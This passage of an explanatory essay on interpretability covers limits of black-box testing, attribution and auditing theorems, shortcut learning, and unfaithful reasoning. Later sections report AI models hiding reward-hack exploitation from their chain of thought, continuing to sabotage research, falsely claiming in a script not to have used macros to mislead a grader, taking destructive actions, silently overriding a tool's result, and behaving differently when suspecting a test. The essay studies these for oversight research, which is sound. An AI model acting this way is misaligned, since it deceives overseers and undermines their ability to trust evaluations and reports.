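Random text is an easy test, though. A description such as "Colorado" will do well against random passages even if the neuron also responds to a rare, unrelated word. Passages that resemble the description but should not activate the neuron would be a harder test. A small average rise in error could also hide a large effect on rare inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the choice of data as a general concern, since one purpose of interpretability research is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

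Larger models can also be harder to explain because each prediction depends on more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each token to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear label, a person tracing one prediction has far more labels to read in the largest model than in the smallest.

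Readable neurons may still be useful even if they don't fully explain the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text, without further training. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The case for readable neurons would be weaker if their descriptions failed on new kinds of text, or if important behaviour depended on the weak activations that the descriptions don't cover. If the descriptions passed those tests across many models, and predicted the effects of interventions at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders, that would weaken the case for mixing. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image network that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, and they took this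 as a sign of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. A circuit in which later neurons did recover a concept from unrelated ones would be strong evidence against his view, but he knows of no published example.

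## What can input-output evidence not settle, even in principle?

One new query can show whether the hospital has network A or network B, although no analysis of the recorded scans can. The sign and the marker are yes/no inputs, so only four scans are possible, and running all four shows exactly how the output depends on them. Real models have passed their tests while relying on the wrong feature. An investigator who suspects that feature and can change it will usually expose the problem with new queries.

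Other questions are harder to settle by querying the network. There may be too many inputs to try, or the question may be about something that doesn't affect any output.

### Too many inputs to try

Network D gives the same answer as A unless its 30 extra yes/no inputs match one exact pattern. A random input matches with probability 1/2^30, or about one in 1.07 billion. The chance that a million random queries include at least one match is

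1 − (1 − 1/2^30)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.0009

or about 0.09%. A 95% chance would take about 3.2 billion queries, which is feasible for a network as small as D. But if the pattern covered 60 inputs instead of 30, it would take over 100,000 years at a million queries a second.

Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help much, because the hidden unit outputs 0 whether 29 of the inputs match the pattern or none do. However, if the interface accepts any number, rather than just 0 or 1, setting one input to 1,000 switches the unit on if the pattern has a 1 in that place and leaves it off if the pattern has a 0. Thirty such queries, one for each input, reveal the whole pattern.

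In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) analyze an auditor who tests whether a model's output depends on a particular feature by querying random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If a share ε of all such pairs give different outputs, testing about (1/ε) · log(1/δ) random pairs is enough to find one with probability 1 − δ. So if a million random pairs show no difference, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 pairs in a million would show one.

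That is good evidence about ordinary use but poor evidence about D, where, for any given input in the pattern, only one pair in 537 million shows that the input matters. It also doesn't protect against someone who knows the pattern and enters it on purpose.

Anyone who has D's weights can read the pattern from their signs and confirm it with one query. Reading the weights saves billions of queries here, but queries alone could still find the rule, since the right input would expose it.

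Explanations that come with the model's answers can save queries too. Yadav and colleagues consider a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. Its owner supplies the nearest counterfactual with each answer. One query then shows whether the classifier depends on a given feature, because the step from the input to its counterfactual is parallel to the weights. This doesn't work for D, which isn't linear. Changing the disease sign always changes D's output, so the nearest counterfactual is that change alone unless 29 of the 30 values already match the pattern. An auditor could therefore collect counterfactuals for years without learning that the pattern exists.

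### Different steps, same answers

Networks A and C agree on every input without negative values, but at (1, −1), A outputs 1 while C outputs ReLU(0) − ReLU(−1) = 0.

No scan has a marker value of −1, so this may look like a technicality. But suppose the hospital updates its software, and the new version records a missing marker as −1 instead of 0. C now gives these outputs:

| Scan | C with the old coding | C with the new coding |
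|---|---|---|
| No sign, no marker | 0 | 0 |
| No sign, marker | 0 | 0 |
| Sign, no marker | 1 | 0 |
| Sign, marker | 1 | 1 |

C misses the disease on every scan without a marker, but A still gets all four right. No test on scans with the old coding could have revealed this difference, because A and C agree on every such scan. Someone who reads C's weights can see that the marker feeds into both hidden units and that its effects cancel only while the second unit is on or the marker is exactly 0.

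An investigator who can enter −1 can distinguish A from C by their outputs, but no query can distinguish the networks f and g, which agree on all inputs although their hidden units compute different things. Yadav and colleagues call a property "testable" if any two models that agree on every input must also agree on the property. Whether the output depends on the marker is testable. Queries can't settle whether a hidden unit carries the marker, or whether a language model carries the 1 when it adds, because these properties aren't testable.

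The questions that input-output evidence cannot settle become important when somebody changes the range of inputs, deletes part of the network or trains it further. Somebody who cares only about the outputs on a fixed range of inputs doesn't need the answers.

### Scores that leave out the answer

Even when a model's outputs would settle a question, an attribution score may not. Bilodeau and colleagues proved their impossibility theorem by treating the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near a particular input. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to choose. Two quantities measure how well a rule for choosing works:

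- specificity, the probability of answering "rises" when the output does rise
- sensitivity, the probability of answering "falls" when the output does fall.

Both are worst-case figures, so each is the probability for whichever model of that type the rule handles worst. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 1/2 for each. Someone who always answers "falls" gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The theorem is that, for certain attribution methods,

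specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Under both conditions, a feature's score in such a model must equal its function's value at the input minus that function's value at the baseline.

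The table shows what this leaves out. Each network has a single input x, the baseline is 0, and the input to explain is x = 1.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score of x | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| 4·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |

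A score of 1 is compatible with all three effects. The score of 0 is more worrying because someone looking for spurious features might take it to mean that the network ignores x.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, for any behaviour the user has in mind near the input, the class of models contains some that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption because they can represent any piecewise linear function. Linear models don't, and attribution scores describe them correctly. The proof starts with any behaviour near the input and changes the function further away to give the score any chosen value.

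Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the problem is common in practice, which a worst-case theorem alone can't show because training may rarely produce such awkward networks. First, they showed that for a simple family of curves, a·x^n − x with a random value of a, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time for a typical baseline. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the real effect with what the scores suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment.

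Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image result counts less against these methods because each "feature" was a single pixel, and few people want to know what one pixel does.

Integrated gradients needs the weights, while SHAP can work from queries alone. Both fail here for the same reason, so access to the internals does not solve the problem by itself.

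Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to state the question precisely and query the model directly to answer it. In their example, ten pixels may contain a watermark, and the model's output never changes faster than its inputs. About 20,000 queries would detect whether a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. However, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach wouldn't find D's rule.

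*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) takes the theorem as support for task-specific methods rather than as a reason to give up on post-hoc explanation. That seems right, because the theorem shows that one kind of summary can't reliably give the answer, but the model's outputs still contain it.

### Checking someone else's explanations

Yadav and colleagues mostly assume that the model's owner is truthful. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) drops that assumption and considers an auditor who can't choose the inputs. For example, a company might use a model to screen job applicants and give each of them an explanation. The question is whether the applicants could find out if the company made the explanations up by pooling their details, decisions and explanations.

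Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a region around the input and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there. For example, a company might tell an applicant that its model rejects everyone with less than two years' experience and no degree. Applicants can check this against others in the same position. An explanation counts as bad if its rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the people in its region, and the applicants want to estimate how many explanations are bad.

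The difficulty depends on locality, λ, the probability that a random person falls into the smallest region. If λ is tiny, an applicant may be the only person in the data covered by the explanation, so nobody can test it. In the extreme case, where the region contains only the applicant, any explanation is correct but useless.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that for any method of auditing, and almost any distribution of data, there is a model with a set of explanations that will defeat the auditor. In a cautious form, their bound is that the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if the number of data points is no more than

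1 / (2592 · λ^(1 − 8ε))

where ε is the error the auditor will tolerate. With λ = 10^−12 and ε = 0.01, this is about 42 million people.

Regions that small are hard to avoid when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the other two to another. A linear rule for a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong on at least a sixth of its region or cover a region with probability at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of features. With 26 features, that limit is about 10^−12. With 50 features, the bound on the amount of data would exceed 10^18, but this figure is only illustrative because the bound was proved for rules that give the same answer throughout a box-shaped region, not for linear rules.

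The proof compares two types of model, one in which about 50% of the explanations are bad and one in which about 54% are. With a tolerance of 0.01, the data provide no information about which type the auditor is testing until some region contains about two dozen people.

Catching a company that invents all its explanations should take less data than telling 50% from 54%. If every region had a probability of 10^−12, ten million applicants would include about 50 pairs who share a region. Those pairs would give a rough idea of how often the rules and the decisions disagree. With 50 features, though, almost certainly no two applicants would share a region.

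Auditing is feasible when the regions are large. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a method that needs data roughly in proportion to 1/λ, and they expect explanations such as anchors to be checkable on tables with few features. They conclude that when the regions are small, a third party needs more access to the model, possibly including its parameters or training data. They do not establish exactly what access would be enough.

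Choosing the queries would help an auditor a great deal. The auditor could take one applicant's explanation, generate many realistic applicants within its region and run the model on them. So the theorem is a strong argument against relying on pooled decisions and explanations, but it doesn't show that an auditor needs the weights. It also doesn't cover Shapley values, which don't come with a region.

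### What stays hard with the weights in hand

Someone who has the weights can run the network on any input, so they can do everything a black-box user can, but some questions may still take too long to answer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how the difficulty of four questions depends on the type of model. The investigator always has the complete model, and all the features and outputs are yes/no values.

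| Question about one input | Decision tree | Single linear unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee the output, whatever the others are? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k features that guarantees the output? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
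| How many ways of filling in the unknown features give the output 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first question is about counterfactuals, the next two are about anchors that must hold without exception, and the last resembles independent filling-in. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, such as a particular change to the features, is easy to check. But unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt, no method can solve every case in polynomial time. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and #P-complete problems involve counting solutions instead of finding one.

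Neural networks are hard to analyse in this way because they can represent any logical formula. For yes/no inputs, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes "x1 and x2". The extra unit in D is an "and" of 30 conditions. Deciding whether a network ever outputs 1 can therefore mean deciding whether any values make a logical formula true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

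An investigator can find the pattern in D's weights because a single unit contains all of it. If thousands of units together determined when a rule applied, an investigator could read every weight and still not know whether any input would trigger the rule. Under cryptographic assumptions, hidden behaviour can be provably infeasible to detect.

If P ≠ NP, the results in the table rule out a method that is fast and correct for every network. They all concern the worst case, which Barceló and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. D, for example, is an easy case of a problem that is hard in general.

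Relaxing the questions doesn't necessarily make them easier. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that considering only realistic inputs leaves such questions about neural networks in the same complexity class. Accepting features that guarantee the output with high probability instead of certainty can even make the problem harder, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026). For a decision tree, finding a set of features that guarantees the output and includes no unnecessary ones takes polynomial time, but the probabilistic version is NP-hard.

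Explaining the whole model can also be harder than explaining one output. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) considers features that determine the output for every input, not just one. Checking whether a set of features does this is coNP-hard even for a single linear unit.

These results are about input features. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines similar questions about circuits, meaning sets of neurons inside the network. Many versions of the search for a small circuit that reproduces the network's output by itself are NP-hard, even for a single input. These problems remain hard for shallow networks, and many of them have no efficient way to find a good approximation.

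They also found that some more modest questions are tractable. An investigator who doesn't need the smallest circuit can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a circuit that still works, and this circuit needs the last neuron removed. It may include other neurons that it doesn't need, but finding it takes at most one run of the network per neuron.

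A circuit found this way may work only for the inputs used to find it. For D, the circuit for the recorded scans is network A, which lacks the unit that recognises the pattern. Adolfi and colleagues distinguish local circuits, which match the network on a known set of inputs, from global circuits, which match it on all possible inputs. They argue that the two differ in how hard they are to find, and that this helps explain why researchers keep finding circuits that look faithful in tests but fail elsewhere.

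In October 2026, AI systems refuted an assumption behind many results about hard problems. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, a restricted form of the formula problem above, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a subexponential method that also counts the solutions.

The results in the table don't depend on the hypothesis, because Barceló and colleagues proved them by translating known hard problems into questions about networks. The conclusion that no polynomial-time method exists for the NP-complete questions requires only P ≠ NP, since an algorithm can be faster than exponential time without running in polynomial time. They also found that, for a restricted type of network, finding the smallest change that alters the output is harder with 36 layers than with 6, but that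 comparison depends on a different assumption about complexity classes.

The refutation does weaken the case for some results about circuits. Adolfi and colleagues show that certain searches are W[1]-hard even when a quantity such as the network's depth is small. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one reason to believe that such problems have no efficient solution. The refutation removes that reason, but it doesn't show that an efficient solution exists.

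The refutation also doesn't make any of these searches faster in practice. OpenAI announced its own algorithm for the same problem on 26 October 2026. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

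## When have correct outputs come from the wrong cause?

In the best-known cases of misplaced trust in a model, the test data usually had the same flaw as the training data, so a model that relied on the flaw passed the test. These cases didn't involve one-in-a-billion inputs or searches that no computer could finish.

Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. A commission of experts apparently confirmed the performance. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tried questioners who didn't know the answers, and Hans failed. He had been reading cues in the questioner's posture (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026) and couldn't answer without seeing the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). Pfungst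 needed only inputs and outputs to test Hans, because he found a question on which a horse that could add would behave differently from one that watched people.

### A photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a similar fault in an image classifier. They compared two models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that isn't a neural network. Both were very accurate on test photographs of horses.

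Heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the network responded mainly to the horse and rider, while the older classifier responded mainly to the lower left corner, where some photographs carried a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that software had collected the images from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. The organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC challenge had overlooked this for years.

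Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the fault by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the older classifier's confidence in the label "horse", but hardly affected the network. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Researchers found this fault by inspecting the model's internals and confirmed it with a few queries. Testing the model on more photographs from the same collection wouldn't have revealed the fault, because they had the same tags. But an investigator without access to the internals could probably have found it too, by covering one patch of each photograph at a time.

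The deep network also had a fault, which the researchers missed when they inspected its heatmaps by hand. They found it with spectral relevance analysis, which computes heatmaps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones, so that a person can review a few groups instead of thousands of images. One group showed that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that software adds to make a photograph square. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

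Neural networks can also learn to use the tag. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network trained on the same collection. This network has a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set, and in 95% of the heatmaps sampled from that range, the tag contributed strongly to the answer "horse".

A high score in a game can be just as misleading. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played an Atari pinball game better than people do. As training went on, its heatmaps stopped highlighting the flippers. The researchers watched the games and saw the network nudging the table to keep the ball rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few hard nudges. The researchers used the heatmaps to decide which games to watch, but anyone who watched closely could have seen the nudging.

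### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Outside data alone revealed several of the clearest cases in medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

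A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The network may have reached 0.931 partly by recognising which hospital each image came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH, so a rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, has an AUC of 0.861.

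Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Its heatmaps highlighted the corners of the images, including the metal markers that technicians use to label left and right.

The loss of accuracy was detectable from the Indiana data without examining the network's internals. Those data alone weren't enough to identify the cause, because Indiana's patients, equipment and labels may also have differed. The ranking rule shows how much a network could gain from information about the hospital, but it doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used it.

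In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested networks trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. In many early COVID-19 datasets, the positive X-rays came from one source and the negative ones from another, so any feature that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. Networks trained on such data had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

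Again, outside data exposed the failure. The researchers then looked for the cause using gradient-based heatmaps and a second network that altered X-rays to make them look positive or negative. Both methods pointed to features such as text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders, as well as to the lungs. Here the internals helped explain a failure the researchers had already found.

A similar problem affects newer models that take both text and images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on medical questions that came with images. The models often answered correctly even with the image removed, and trivial changes to the prompt could change their answers. Anyone with query access can run this test. It shows that a correct answer to the full question doesn't prove that the model used the image. It can't determine whether the model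 relied on clues in the wording or remembered the question from its training data.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Networks A and B in the earlier example fit the scan data equally well, so which one training produces could depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They tested how much it matters by training image networks that differed only in their random starting point.

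Fifty such networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on deliberately pixelated ones. Medical models showed similar differences. Networks that were equally good at detecting an eye disease in ordinary tests performed differently on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

These results come from tests designed to resemble deployment, not from hospitals that had installed the models. They still show that a buyer can't tell from ordinary accuracy which of several networks will work well with a new camera. Testing on more varied data exposed the differences without anyone reading the weights. An explanation of one network may also not apply to the next version, even if the company trains both on the same data and gets the same accuracy.

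### Orbits without gravity

A model can also pass every test of its original task without having learned what people assume it has. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets moving around stars and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences to predict the planets' positions. The model's predictions for solar systems it hadn't seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation in the positions.

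The simulations followed Newton's law of gravity:

F = G · m1 · m2 / r²

where F is the force between the planet and the star, m1 and m2 are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model predicted positions by working out this force, it should be easy to train it to report the force. The researchers first trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

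The researchers then trained the model to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. For one sample, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m1)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, they ran the same procedure on a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law every time.

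Researchers found something similar in models trained on move sequences from Othello. The models' preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time or more. But when the researchers trained a model further to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The model had recovered enough of the board to choose a legal move, but not all of it.

Further training on a new task exposed the problem in both cases. Ordinary orbit predictions would not have exposed it, however many were tested, because they were almost perfect. The researchers didn't inspect the hidden layers, but further training does require more than ordinary query access.

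This test measures what the model learns easily from a small amount of new data, which is only indirect evidence of how it calculated the orbits. Predicting orbits well also doesn't require forces. Johannes Kepler did it in the early 1600s, decades before Newton published his law, by treating each orbit as an ellipse. The model's accuracy is a good reason to trust its prediction of where a planet will be next week, but not a good reason to assume it has learned about gravity.

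*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the same model's internals to find out why it had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of random numbers to be adjusted in training, so neighbouring bins started out as unrelated as distant ones. After training, Liu and colleagues used a probe to read each bin's position from its list, and got an R² of about 0.86. This is much better than chance, but at that accuracy a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model with such imprecise positions can't compute the distance r reliably, so it would be unlikely to calculate a force that depends on r² accurately. However, the probe could detect only a simple, linear encoding, and the model might in principle have stored positions more accurately in another form.

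They then trained new transformers on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions the model could see. With a long history, a transformer fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit and continued the curve, as Kepler might have. With only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the gravitational force. The reason is that over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

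next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration comes from the gravitational force. Two positions are therefore enough for a model that calculates the force, but not for one that has to work out the shape of the whole orbit. The internals showed which method each transformer used, and helped to explain why the original model had learned neither of them well.

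### Reasons that leave out the hint

A language model's stated reasons can be misleading, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was, so they are not a reliable way to check for wrong causes without special tools.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested whether models' explanations mention cues deliberately added to influence their answers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and asked them to explain their reasoning before answering. Some prompts included examples whose correct answer was always A, while others included an answer suggested by the user. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the wrong answer the cue pointed to, and only one mentioned the cue.

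In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to models trained to write long chains of thought. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers adjusted both figures for answers that changed by chance.

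Researchers trained models in six settings where a planted flaw gave high scores for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

In both studies, researchers exposed the problem with queries, comparing answers with and without a cue, and didn't need activations or weights. But they had planted the cue themselves, so they knew what to change. Someone who reads a single answer and its tidy explanation wouldn't know which cue to test. The problem is even harder to notice when a hint points to the right answer, because the answer looks fine and nobody has a reason to check it.

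### Written reasoning in newer models

More recent evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for trust. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful than GPT-5.6 Sol's for spotting bad behaviour.

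The Mythos result is about what the model can do, so it doesn't prove that Mythos omits important steps from its chain of thought in ordinary use. But when a model can solve a hard task only by writing out the steps, a reader can expect to see most of them. That expectation becomes less reasonable as the model gets better at solving such tasks without writing out the steps.

Training can also make written reasoning less trustworthy. If the reward function has access to the chain of thought, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a technical error that affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic, the error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. Redwood Research considers this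 a significant reason to doubt that the models' reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave, but doesn't establish how much the error changed the reasoning.

Written reasoning can still reveal things that a model's other outputs conceal. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* summarises a test in which models had to continue a task that already contained small actions undermining a piece of research. Claude Mythos Preview kept undermining the research in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. In those cases, its visible actions and replies were also much more likely to contradict its chain of thought. Someone could have noticed the contradiction by comparing the two, without seeing any activations.

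### The right number from the wrong place

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number.

The user had asked for a calculation by the tool, but the answer didn't come from the tool. Because the answer was correct, even a user who knew the right answer would have had no reason to complain. The researchers discovered the mismatch by controlling the tool's output and comparing it with the reply, which didn't require access to the model's internals.

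Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used the internals to find where 491 came from. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, suggested that the model had computed the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that earlier result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The autoencoders' descriptions mentioned deception only when the model reported the number. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

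In one training example, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros, which are short commands that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. A careful reader of the script could find the macro. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it added the line to mislead whatever would grade the task.

Later audits used internals for the same purpose. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. The actions were visible from outside, but the internals are evidence of whether the model made an honest mistake, which could affect how its developers try to fix the problem.

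### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in them much as it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't, and it didn't mention suspecting a test in its written reasoning. But a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

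If the model behaved well because it suspected a test, its output was correct for the wrong reason, and we can infer little from it about what the model would do to a real engineer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this suspicion was in seven tests of the model's alignment and nine of its capabilities. They generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random positions in each response, and another language model judged whether any of the descriptions showed awareness of being tested. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with this judge on 97% of them.

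In 10 of the 16 tests, the procedure flagged more than 5% of responses, and in seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. For comparison, the same procedure flagged two of 50 real sessions (4%) with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing tests.

The 5% threshold leaves little room for error. Because one description is enough to flag a response, a judge that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of responses if its errors were independent:

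1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049

The procedure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, suspicion appeared more often in the model's own text than in the descriptions, probably because the descriptions covered only 50 positions in a response of thousands of tokens.

Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers had no known correct values to compare the measurements against. Instead, they used three other ways to raise or lower the model's suspicion and checked whether the measurements rose or fell with it.

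- They compared tests with real use. The measurements were generally higher in the tests.
- They added a direction to the activations, calculated from the difference between a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a matching prompt that didn't. In all six tests they tried, adding this direction raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts for 11 tests to look more realistic. For example, an exam question in chemistry became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every test, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

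A measurement that only reflected how much the text resembled an exam would pass the first and third checks, even if the model had no view about its own situation. The second check is less vulnerable to this problem because the prompt stays the same. But the direction it uses came from prompts about testing, so it may represent the topic of testing instead of a belief about being tested. Together, the checks make it likely that the descriptions pick up something related to suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that their measure rises and falls with the model's belief, not that a reading of 20% means the model is 20% sure.

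The researchers might have found the same thing by asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. They preferred to read the activations because a follow-up question could lead the model to detect clues it had missed the first time, and the model might not answer honestly.

By the time of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic was using internals to look for cases where awareness of a test affected what the model did. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of being tested to a specific choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, lists the share of transcripts that reached this level:

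| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema's main objection is that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because nobody seems to be in danger. The percentages don't distinguish these possibilities. They also don't show how many of the choices would have been different without the suspicion, since a model can have more than one reason for a choice.

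One way to find out would be to run the same tests while reducing the model's suspicion, either by making the prompts more realistic or by changing the activations, and compare the model's behaviour. The first method only requires querying the model. But a prompt that looks realistic to the people who wrote it may still make the model suspicious, and they might not be able to tell from the outputs alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

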